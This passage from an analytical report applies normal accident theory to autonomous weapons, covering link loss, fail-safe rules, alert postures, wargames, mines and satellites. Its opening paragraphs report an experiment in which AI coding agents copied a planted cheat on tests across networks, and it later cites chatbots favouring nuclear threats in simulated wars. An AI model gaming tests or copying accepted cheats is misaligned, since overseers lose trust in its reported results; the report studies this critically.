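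Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, as in the honeycomb swarm, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

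Corrections had less effect than approvals. When an agent's cheat had been marked as accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82 per cent of agents still cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. This may be a concern for any military network in which AI planners share a list of confirmed targets, because one planner's mistake could influence the others more than a later doubt would.

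The experiments show that learned agents can develop a shared fault through ordinary cooperation. How often this would happen in a weapon network is unknown, and the percentages are not a sound estimate of it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The agents also had a reason to copy the cheat, since cheating was the only way to pass. A recogniser that labels camera images on a drone does not read its neighbours' reasoning or look for a way round a test.

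### How far does learning move a weapon?

Of the eight scoring questions, machine learning most often changes the answer on "limited understanding" from no to yes. It also changes the answer on "shared parts" to yes if several weapons use one model. The answer on "indirect information" is often yes even without machine learning, and the answer on "feedback" changes only if the software's outputs influence its later inputs.

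The placements below compare weapons that use written rules with hypothetical versions that use a learned recogniser. The gun system includes its operator. The drone battery includes the crew, the control station and six drones that run the same software, and its placement is for an ordinary day of war. The Patriot battery includes its headquarters, data links and nearby friendly aircraft.

| System and operating state | Written rules | Learned recogniser |
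|---|---|---|
| Point-defence gun alone, automatic, under attack | Mostly linear | Near the middle |
| Drone battery, supervised, one drone circling | Near the middle | Complex |
| Networked Patriot battery, automatic, under attack | Complex | Complex |

Learning therefore makes the most difference to fairly simple weapons. The Patriot network already gets a yes on all four complexity questions, so learning cannot raise its score, although it could add hidden connections. The gun's move is the most debatable, because its extra yes comes from opacity alone. If the gun can attack only fast objects coming straight at the ship, even an opaque recogniser has few chances to cause a surprise.

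Machine learning has little direct effect on coupling, since it does not make an incoming missile fly faster or take away a spare launcher. The exception is "fast spread", which depends on how long people need to notice and understand a failure. If the display shows the same clean symbol in rain and in sunshine, an operator with 22 seconds to decide may see no reason to doubt it in that time. For one such failure, Shaya suggests that the software could compare the viewing angle with the angles in its training library and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would reveal a hidden weakness, but it would help only if the analyst had time to look.

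## Does autonomy on board the weapon loosen or tighten coupling?

A recogniser can run at a ground station or on the weapon. Moving it on board and letting the weapon act on its results changes what the weapon depends on and who can still stop it. There are good arguments both that this loosens coupling and that it tightens it, but they are mostly about different kinds of coupling.

### The argument for looser coupling

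A remotely controlled drone needs a radio link, a control station and an available operator. If any of these fails, the drone can't finish its mission, and a fault in the station can send it to the wrong place. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself needs none of them once it is in the air. If one central computer controls a formation of 100 drones, its failure can stop or misdirect them all. The formation depends much less on that computer if each drone controls itself.

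Armed forces expect to need this independence. In *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, a US defence research presentation, Sablon (2025) predicts that soldiers will be scattered for long periods with intermittent communications, while machines do more of their work. UNIDIR also suggests that a commander who wants to surprise the enemy may value radio silence more than the ability to watch a weapon and shut it down.

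Fear of hacking is another possible reason to cut the link, but Scharre thinks this would usually be a bad trade. Hackers would have fewer ways in, though malware could still get in during maintenance, for example from a USB stick. A successful hack could also do more damage, because nobody could retake control of the weapon in flight.

### The argument for tighter coupling

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that automation can tighten coupling by removing slack, which it describes as time, visibility and the opportunity for a person to intervene. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a stock market circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. Because each attack needs the person's approval, a fault does not automatically lead to a series of wrong attacks.

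He gives an example from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two US F-15Es went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One crew launched a missile at coordinates from headquarters, and an officer on the aircraft steered it using its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the image became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

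The officer used judgement and improvised, which a missile without a person in control might not have done. But the officer also needed a working link to the missile. If jamming had cut that link during those twelve seconds, the missile might well have hit the church.

A person who fails to prevent the first mistake can still prevent later ones. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 accepted the computer's wrong label, but people could then stop the battery from firing again. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, because the same misidentification and missing reply were likely to occur together again. This is a reasonable guess about something that did not happen. Human control did not prevent the second shootdown, which had a different cause.

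People add little slack if they have no time or do not question the machine. In flight simulator experiments cited by Horowitz and colleagues, participants with very good but imperfect automation tended to miss problems that it did not report. They also trusted it over their own judgement when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger. Scharre notes that in chess, a human partner added nothing to a computer with only 30 to 60 seconds per move.

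A pause can also be automatic, as with stock market circuit breakers. A drone that can make only one attack per flight has some of the same protection, even without a link. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation can give decision-makers more time by processing information faster. In air defence, as the earlier time budget showed, this works only if the computer then waits for their decision.

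### Three kinds of coupling

| Coupling | Question | Usual effect of deciding on board |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the link | What happens if the link or control station fails? | Looser |
| Sensing to firing | After the weapon detects a target, how long can a person still stop the attack? | Tighter, if a person previously had time to judge |
| Reaction between forces | How soon does one side's action make the other side act? | Tighter, if weapons on both sides respond without waiting for people |

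The argument for looser coupling is about dependence on the communications link, while Scharre's circuit breaker is mainly about the time between sensing and firing, and either can change without the other. A supervised autonomous weapon can select and fire on targets without human approval, but it keeps a link so that a person can stop it. If the link fails, the weapon can still carry out its mission, but it loses that safeguard.

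Most supervised weapons in use when Scharre wrote largely avoided this problem because they were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where operators had wired connections to the weapon and could physically disable it. Operators of a distant drone have no wired connection to it and can't physically disable it.

### A drone loses contact

Suppose a drone with several missiles is 60 km from its crew, searching for missile launchers on an ordinary day of war. The crew approve an attack on one launcher, but jamming cuts their link to the drone before it fires. The system is the drone, its crew, the link and all the forces and civilians in the search area.

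Designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do next. Scharre distinguishes three rules for using force without contact:

- A **fail-safe** drone attacks only targets that people have already approved, and does not use lethal force to defend itself.
- A **fail-dangerous** drone follows the same rule for attacks but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- A **fail-deadly** drone may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

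These rules do not determine where the drone flies, so a drone that waits could be fail-safe or fail-dangerous. The main combinations affect the three couplings differently:

| What the drone does | Dependence on the link | Sensing to firing | Reaction between forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns without firing | Tight, because jamming ends the mission | Loose, with no attack | Loose |
| Waits without firing | Near the middle, because it can resume if contact returns | Loose | Mostly loose |
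| Waits but may defend itself | Near the middle | Tight in self-defence | Tighter, because an approaching aircraft could start a fight |
| Attacks the approved launcher | Loose | Tight, because nobody can cancel | Tighter, because it may attack after an order to stop |
| Searches for new targets | Loose | Tight for every target | Tight if the enemy responds quickly |

Returning is the safest choice for anyone in the search area, but it lets the enemy defeat the mission with a jammer. Waiting keeps the mission possible until the fuel runs low, but an armed drone that does not respond to commands can keep its own side out of an area even if it never fires. Scharre, crediting John Borrie, compares this to accidentally laying a minefield.

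A jammed drone that attacks the approved launcher is doing much the same as a homing missile after launch. The risk is that something may have changed since the approval, such as a bus stopping beside the launcher. If the drone searches for new targets instead, no person has judged them, and jamming has turned a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one.

Under the 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost contact could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could therefore return, wait or attack a launcher its operator had already approved, but could not look for others. This rule did not cover weapons classed as autonomous. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says it is a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop, a person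 who approves each attack.

Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision made some self-defence weapons easier to develop by exempting them from a senior review. The exemption applies to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, target equipment rather than people, and are supervised by an operator. An operator cannot supervise a drone that has lost contact, so the exemption would not clearly cover a fail-dangerous drone in that state.

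A fail-deadly system can include a delay before it acts. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation after a surprise nuclear attack. Accounts differ, but Horowitz and colleagues write that, once activated, it would look for signs of a nuclear explosion and then check for communications with the General Staff. It would then wait between about 15 minutes and an hour, and proceed if no order to halt arrived. The delay provided some slack, but only if people could still get an order through.

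#### What jamming changes

To compare holding fire with attacking without approval, suppose the software on drones of this kind labels 100 objects as launchers and is wrong about ten. When the link works, a person approves every real launcher and catches four out of five mistakes. Assume that jamming is equally likely for right and wrong labels, and that a drone that holds fire loses its chance to attack.

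| Link blocked | Drones hold fire | Drones attack anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times in 100 | 63 launchers, 1.4 wrong objects | 90 launchers, 4.4 wrong objects |
| 90 times in 100 | 9 launchers, 0.2 wrong objects | 90 launchers, 9.2 wrong objects |

In the first row, the link works for 70 objects, of which 63 are launchers and seven are not. A person misses one mistake in five, so the drones attack an average of 1.4 of those seven. If the drones also attack the other 30 objects, they hit 27 more launchers and three more objects that are not launchers.

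If the drones attack even when the link is jammed, jamming no longer affects how many launchers they hit, which is the benefit of depending less on the link. But jamming now increases the number of wrong attacks, because it prevents a person from checking the target between sensing and firing. The enemy can therefore influence how often these checks happen.

### Does decentralising reduce coupling?

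Williams and Yampolskiy claim more generally that decentralising reduces coupling and increases complexity, while centralising does the reverse. They present this as part of normal accident theory and give no data for it. Their claim differs slightly from Perrow's dilemma because it describes what each kind of control does to a system, whereas Perrow asked what kind of control a system needs. He answered that tight coupling calls for central control and complexity for local control.

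Their claim that autonomy loosens coupling is right for the link between drone and headquarters, since a drone that decides for itself can do without headquarters. It is wrong for the steps from sensing to firing if moving the decision on board removes a pause in which someone at headquarters could have stopped the attack. Their claim that autonomy adds complexity is easier to support. UNIDIR warns that when poor communications lead operators to give weapons more freedom, interactions involving those weapons may be hidden from view. But the added complexity may be small for a lone drone over open sea.

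On-board autonomy might seem to solve Perrow's dilemma, because people at the centre can set rules that each weapon applies on the spot. High reliability theorists make a similar claim about human organisations with a strong safety culture.

The comparison fails when something happens that the rules don't cover. Perrow's case for local control depended on people who could make sense of odd failures. A drone's computer is near the equipment, but it may have no way to detect that its rules no longer fit. Only one of about thirty Soviet command centres obeyed the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s. If they had all been run by copies of a program designed to carry out valid-looking orders, probably all of them would have obeyed.

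### A rival meaning of "tightly coupled"

A 2015 Pentagon report, *Technical Assessment: Autonomy*, uses these terms in nearly the opposite way. It describes a range of systems from "tightly coupled to loosely coupled" (quoted in Hall, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, 2017). In its tightly coupled systems, a person and a machine work closely together, as when software alerts a soldier to a threat. Its loosely coupled systems work with less human input, such as a strike platform whose communications are degraded or blocked.

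The US C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, tracks incoming shells and automatically creates no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, but a person has to approve each shot. By the Pentagon report's definition this is tight coupling, because the person and the machine work together on every shot. For Scharre, the person's approval makes the coupling looser. The two definitions also give opposite results for a drone that attacks without contact with its crew, which is loosely coupled to the crew but tightly coupled from sensing to firing.

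UNIDIR also confuses complexity with coupling when it says that machine learning systems tend to be tightly coupled because many rely on a single, largely opaque network. Opacity is a reason to call a system complex, but it does not by itself mean that a failure will spread quickly.

### Which answer applies?

Onboard autonomy loosens coupling if the harm is a failed mission, or if the failure starts in the link or control station. It tightens coupling if the harm is a mistaken attack that a person would otherwise have had the time and information to stop. If the threat leaves almost no time, as with a missile close to a ship, removing human approval of the first shot changes little. Removing it for later shots may still matter if a person could have stopped them.

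Counting the yes answers to the eight scoring questions can hide this trade. If the link was the only route to the goal, letting the weapon decide on board may change "fixed method" from yes to no. Removing the person's check may also change "fast spread" from no to yes. If both answers change, the total stays the same even though the system has a different weakness.

When a weapon's coupling is disputed, testers could run the same mission with the operator's link working and with it cut, with both real targets and lookalikes in the search area. If the weapon completes as many missions without the link, it depends only loosely on the link. If wrong attacks increase when the link is cut, the operator was providing useful slack; otherwise, the operator was adding little protection in those conditions.

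Testers should also measure how long operators take to notice a mistake and stop the attack, and compare this with the time between detection and the last moment when stopping is possible. A stop button that appears for ten seconds doesn't help if operators usually need fifteen.

A test of one weapon cannot measure how opposing forces react to each other. Measuring that would take an exercise in which the opposing side does not know the weapon's rules. Observers would mainly need to see whether one mistaken attack leads to further attacks before commanders on either side can stop them.

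## How do alerts and crises move a weapon network on the chart?

How quickly opposing forces react to each other depends largely on their alert posture, which commanders can change in minutes without altering any equipment. The same radars, software and missiles can therefore have several places on Perrow's chart. An alert usually changes five things:

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer checks | An officer no longer has to confirm a target with headquarters | Tighter coupling |
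| Authority moves down | A battery commander may fire without asking | Less dependence on headquarters, but a shorter path from sensing to firing |
| Weapons made ready | Launchers go from standby to ready | Tighter coupling |
| More sensor reports | More patrols fly and more radars are on | More complexity |
| Less time | Opposing forces move closer together | Tighter coupling |

### Hold, tight and free

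Air defence units in the US and other NATO forces have a firing state that makes part of this visible:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at aircraft identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at anything not identified as friendly.

Despite its name, "weapons free" produces the tightest coupling. It differs from "weapons tight" mainly in how crews treat an unknown aircraft. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft return from a mission and ten fail to answer the IFF query. Under weapons tight, the crew should not fire at those ten unless something else marks them as hostile. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at all ten, so a broken transponder leads directly to permission to shoot. But an enemy aircraft that stays silent has a better chance of getting through under weapons tight.

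A firing state also applies to every encounter while it is in force. Scharre cites a Pentagon review of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which counted 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. That made millions of possible encounters, so even a tiny chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy in each one could lead to a shootdown.

The firing state is only one part of coupling. Under weapons tight, a battery in automatic mode can still fire within seconds if its software labels a false track as hostile. Even weapons hold allows firing in self-defence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves.

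### From loose to tight coupling

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an article adapted from his 1983 book, the political scientist Paul Bracken applies the idea of coupling to nuclear forces as a whole. He calls the shift from loose to tight coupling the greatest single change in these forces over the previous 25 years. The shift happened because both superpowers connected their warning systems to the command of their weapons, so a disturbance in one part could quickly affect the rest.

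He argues that conventional forces had survived because they were loosely coupled and could sacrifice one part to save the whole. Nuclear forces could not accept such a loss, since one enemy submarine might destroy much of a country's bomber force or kill its leaders. Commanders therefore tried to manage every small threat from the centre, using immediate warning and prearranged reactions.

Bracken worried about several errors happening at once during an alert, when commanders have removed some of the checks against accidental war. "That, after all, is what it means to go on alert," he writes. He thought a single faulty chip was very unlikely to start a war in peacetime, when the many checks were in place. NORAD had dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982.

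#### Four reports in one night

His main example comes from 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, the Hungarian uprising was under way, and Moscow had sent London and Paris a strong warning. That night, four alarming reports arrived:

| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
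| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had mechanical trouble |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

Each report made the others more believable, and General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the events might trigger NATO's operations plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

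Bracken adds that such coincidences become more likely as warning systems cover more of the world. A calculation supports him. Suppose each source independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false but alarming report on a given night. With ten sources, four or more such reports arrive together about once in a thousand nights. With 40 sources, it happens about one night in seven. Staff used to the smaller system would badly overestimate the significance of such a coincidence in the larger one.

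The Suez crisis is good evidence of interactive complexity, because unrelated events combined into a false picture that nobody had planned for. It is weaker evidence of tight coupling, since no attack followed.

#### Two forces as one system

In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the US east coast, where they could have struck bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The US Navy's underwater sensors tracked them. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft, partly to let the Soviets know it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon moved back out.

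Bracken takes this as evidence that two opposing forces can behave as one system, because each side's sensors watch the other and each precaution can look like a threat. Here, though, the reactions calmed the situation. Each side had time to interpret a single move, and most of the other forces stayed where they were. Bracken argues that this would be much harder on high alert, with many moves at once.

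Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, describes the American and Soviet command systems as a "system of systems" that could have failed even if every part had worked. He thinks the American regional commands were separate enough to damp errors, while the centralised Soviet system spread them. The Soviet record supports this only partly. The simulated attack of January 1978 reached every higher command centre, but nearly all the missile centres ignored the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s.

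Hayes also observes that US conventional forces in the Pacific increasingly operate as a network and depend on communications that may fail in a war. These forces may therefore be losing some of the loose coupling that Bracken thought had protected conventional forces.

### How good is the comparison with 1914?

Bracken compares nuclear alerts with the outbreak of the First World War. He writes that nothing malfunctioned in 1914, but that each country's mobilisation set off others, in steps that could move Europe towards war but not back. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, William Odom, who had taken one of the false warning calls, told a Harvard seminar that US nuclear planning reminded him of 1914.

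The details in the review suggest that Europe in 1914 was tightly coupled but not very complex, which puts it closer to a dam than to Three Mile Island on Perrow's chart. Everyone involved could see the sequence, since governments understood that a Russian war with Austria meant war with Germany, and the plans unfolded as written. Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone. The general in charge of mobilisation objected that this would call up too few troops and disrupt a full mobilisation later, so the Tsar approved the full plan. Russia thus had only one workable method, which is a sign of tight coupling.

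People also had more time to change course in 1914. According to the review, the plans took two or three days to unfold, compared with perhaps 20 minutes for a nuclear war in the 1980s. The Tsar heard the arguments and made a choice, so railway timetables are only part of the explanation.

One war is also a poor guide to how often alerts run out of control. Horowitz and colleagues cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen", and add that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. According to The New York Review of Books, warnings in several Cold War crises arrived late or not at all, and messages failed to get through. Those failures are hard to reconcile with Bracken's picture of nuclear forces in which everything affects everything else. The comparison does support the narrower claim that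 prearranged responses can remove slack even when no equipment fails.

### Authority granted in advance

Leaders can also give others permission in advance to use force in particular circumstances, which is called pre-delegated authority. Nathan Twining, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 1966 that common sense required the president to grant this authority for nuclear weapons, in case an attack destroyed Washington.

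According to the review's summary of Bracken's account, authority passed to the highest surviving member of the chain of command. If the president and then SAC's command centres fell silent, individual bomber crews could proceed. Killing the country's leaders would therefore not disarm the United States, and an enemy would have to negotiate a ceasefire with five separate commands. Like a weapon with onboard autonomy, such a force depends less on its headquarters but is harder to stop.

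An officer with advance permission to fire can still decide not to, whereas software will fire when its firing conditions are met. But delegating to people is not safe either. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo after US depth charges hit the submarine and it could not contact Moscow (Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*).

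### Armed patrols in a crisis

Keating also describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy enforces the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to pass. The threat might deter the Soviets because the system would fire without another order from Kennedy. He would be like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that software is hard to show to an opponent. A government might give up the freedom to stop without convincing anyone that it had done so.

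Automated patrols on both sides could also react to each other. Suppose two countries patrol a strait with armed drones, and each country's software keeps two more drones there than it counts on the other side. The first country has four drones, the second responds with six, and the first increases its patrol to eight. After ten responses, one side has 24 drones and the other has 22. This takes ten days if staff approve one increase a day, but five minutes if the software responds every 30 seconds.

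The build-up comes from the feedback loop between the two programs. Neither program has malfunctioned, and each rule makes sense on its own. Neither country would find the loop by testing its own drones. One country can end the build-up without an agreement by limiting its patrol. If it stops at 12, the other stops at 14.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme version. Leaders who want to look tough program stricter rules into border drones, and one violation triggers an automatic response that causes a deeper violation. Reversing the process is difficult in practice and makes the leaders look weak. The scenario is invented and doesn't show how likely such a cascade is, but it identifies a political reason why people might not use the slack they have.

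### Wargames with autonomous weapons

No two countries are known to have fought a crisis like this, so wargames provide most of the evidence. The best-known one is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Its players represented China, the United States and US allies in a future East Asia where both sides had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. Fukuda (2020), for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, recounts the moves:

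1. The United States and Japan held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US players did not understand the move, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
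5. China fired missiles at the US and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so a country might tighten coupling to send a message. China's mild response to the first move suggests that the message may not get through.

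Fukuda's account is stronger evidence of complexity than of speed. The US players could not interpret a decision by China's AI, and China may have seen attacks on uncrewed vehicles as low-risk even though they led to the loss of a crewed submarine. RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. But the two sides in the game differed in both respects, so the game cannot separate the effect of who decides from the effect of who is in the line of fire. RAND called the work exploratory, and other players might have acted differently.

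#### An AI defence system near Taiwan

A larger experiment tested how people set the rules for an autonomous weapon. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams, which advised a US president during a fictional crisis with China in 2026. According to the players' briefing, Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a new AI system that had never been used in a crisis linked all the defences of a carrier group. It could fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person, and full autonomy made it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat.

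The researchers assigned teams at random to be told that the system's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, so the experiment gives no evidence that people adjust the controls to suit the system's quality. However, with about 12 teams for each of the four combinations, it could have missed a moderate effect.

In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of what each team had advised, and it accidentally killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' responses then depended on whether China tried to escalate or to keep the situation stable.

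In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a version in which players advised China's president instead. They learned that the system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group still required a person to approve each shot, even as the crisis worsened. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed US soldiers, and the United States then moved towards an alliance with Taiwan.

The organisers scripted the malfunctions, so these games don't measure how often such weapons fail. They do show that people may choose to keep slack when machines would let them act faster. But the players were in a conference room, and a crew under missile attack might choose differently.

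Most other recent games test AI as a leader or adviser, not as a weapon. In November 2025, the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) project used a fictional Arctic crisis to test whether AI could convincingly play an opposing state. Keating reports that a King's College London study found chatbots very likely to use nuclear threats and tactical nuclear weapons in simulated wars. By contrast, the AI players in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) initially avoided war. These results depend heavily on the scenario and are weak evidence about a missile battery or a drone patrol.

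### Can automation reduce the pressure to fire?

Automation can also loosen coupling in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues argue that faster processing of sensor data could save time and show leaders that no surprise attack is under way. Automated retargeting can loosen coupling too. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues think both were comfortable with this partly because computers could reportedly restore the targets in about ten seconds.

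The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose, according to former officers. The Soviet Union kept it secret from the United States because it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning.

More information can also make people more afraid. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to judge whether the United States was gaining the ability to win with a first strike. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears.

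The benefit also depends on what the other side does. Horowitz and colleagues note that fast automated reactions may give one country more time but be harmful if both countries have them. They expect countries that doubt they could retaliate to accept the most risk. Automation is therefore easier to justify when it informs leaders or protects their ability to respond later than when it reacts to an opponent's move before anyone has interpreted it.

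### One network in three states

A hypothetical coastal defence network shows the combined effect of these changes. It consists of two missile batteries, six armed patrol drones, and the radars, links, software, crews and headquarters that connect them. The system analysed here includes this network, civil and friendly aircraft within range, and a rival country's forces. The harm considered is a mistaken attack that leads to further attacks.

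| | Peacetime | Alert | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing state | Hold | Tight | Free |
| Launchers | Standby | Ready | Ready |
| Who may fire | Regional headquarters | Battery commander | Computer, unless an operator stops it |
| Rival forces | Rarely in range | Patrolling nearby | Attacking |
| Interactions | Near the middle | Complex | Complex |
| Coupling | Loose | Near the middle | Tight |

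In peacetime, the network already has two of Perrow's signs of complexity. Its units share parts, because they all use the same tracks, and its operators have only indirect information, because they see only sensor data. An alert adds feedback, because the rival's patrols now react to the network's own, and limited understanding, because staff may be unable to explain those reactions in time.

In peacetime, the answer to every coupling question is no. On alert, "fixed method" becomes yes because crews follow preset permissions, and "fast spread" becomes yes because a mistaken shot could bring a response before headquarters understands what happened. In combat, "no delay" also becomes yes because the network could lose its radars if it waited. If the batteries were already in automatic mode during the alert, coupling would be tight then as well as in combat.

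The network is further into the dangerous quadrant in combat than during an alert, but a mistake may be worse during an alert because a wrong shot could start a war. In combat, a wrong shot can kill people and prolong a war that has already begun.

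## How do undersea, space, cyber and land systems differ?

The crews of the coastal network could see ships on radar and call off an attack by radio. With a minefield in the same strait, they might be able to do neither. Four facts about a weapon's setting explain most such differences: how well people can communicate with the weapon, how long harm takes to develop, how cluttered the surroundings are, and whether anyone can stop or undo an action. Clutter mainly adds complexity, because it brings in things the designers did not plan for. The speed of harm and the chance to stop or undo an action mainly affect coupling. Communication affects both complexity and coupling, because a link that carries orders to stop can carry errors just as easily.

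Most of the weapons below have no public accident record like Patriot's, so their placements are inferences from how they work.

### Undersea mines and uncrewed submarines

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so people mostly have to use sound to communicate with a submerged weapon. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. A message therefore takes about 20 seconds to cover 30 km, and noise may drown it out. An uncrewed submarine can come up to use its radio, but this may reveal its position.

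CAPTOR, a US Cold War mine, was a capsule moored to the seabed with a torpedo inside. The Navy withdrew it in 2001, according to Seapower, and is now buying a successor called Hammerhead. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026), Hammerhead's sensors listen for submarines, its computer determines whether a contact is hostile, and the capsule releases a torpedo that homes in on the target by itself. The Navy has ordered 188 more Hammerheads for completion by October 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*.

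Sources differ on how much control people keep over the Hammerhead mine. Lundquist's *Medusa & Hammerhead to Modernize Underwater Mining* calls it fully autonomous, while Marine Technology Reporter (2024) says it has remote control, unlike CAPTOR. Both can be right if a commander can switch the mine on and off but does not approve each attack. The magazine adds that remote control makes it legal to lay the mine in peacetime, though it cites no legal authority. A navy could then lay a minefield in advance and arm it during a crisis, so the minefield's coupling would depend on the navy's alert level. The public descriptions do not give the range of the control signal or show that it could stop an attack once a submarine was passing.

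Poor communication also keeps one mine's error from spreading to others. If a mine's sensor fails and it fires at a whale, the next mine does not receive a false report, whereas a drone in a data-sharing salvo would. But the mines may still use the same file of submarine sounds, and commanders may have no way to correct an error in it.

Lawmakers tried to deal with the lack of recall through fail-safe rules long before mines had computers. The Hague Convention of 1907, as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored ones must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, the convention strictly applies only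 to contact mines, not sensor-triggered ones, although it has influenced customary law.

Mines can remain a danger long after the decision to lay them, as they did in the Strait of Hormuz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Iran began laying mines there in March 2026, which an Iranian deputy foreign minister denied, and that US officials later thought Iran could not find them all. During a shaky ceasefire in late April, experts told Toropin and McHugh (2026) that clearing the mines could still take months. Clearing the main routes took four and a half months, according to Kazianis (2026) in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that even then, a maritime information centre warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the shipping lanes. None of these accounts includes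 the type of mine, so the case is evidence about how hard mines are to recall, not about automatic target recognition.

An armed undersea minefield without a working communications link is near the middle for complexity, because its mines share a sound file and its commanders have only indirect information. It is tightly coupled even if it waits for months, because its commanders cannot disarm it remotely, and the same is true of a loitering munition that its crew cannot recall. A disarmed minefield with a working link is loosely coupled.

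Large uncrewed submarines are different because they move slowly and can turn back. The US Navy wants to use them to lay Hammerheads covertly, according to a 2024 Congressional Research Service report quoted by Lundquist. While such a submarine is in transit and out of contact, it is mostly linear and moderately coupled. Planners could still program it to lay its mines only if it received a fresh go-ahead at its last scheduled contact.

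### Satellites and interceptors in orbit

Satellites follow paths that operators can calculate days ahead, and most stay in regular radio contact with the ground. This gives people far more warning of a possible collision than the crew of a ship or aircraft usually gets.

Satellites in SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, avoid collisions automatically. Operators compare predicted orbits, and if a close approach looks too risky, the satellite changes its path without waiting for a person. SpaceX told US regulators that its satellites had made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025. That is almost 800 a day, too many for staff to consider one by one.

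Each manoeuvre also makes other operators' predictions out of date. If two companies both move their satellites to avoid a collision, they could put them on a new collision course. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a SpaceX Starlink satellite. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the latest warnings. There was no collision, partly because the warning had come days in advance and one side could act alone.

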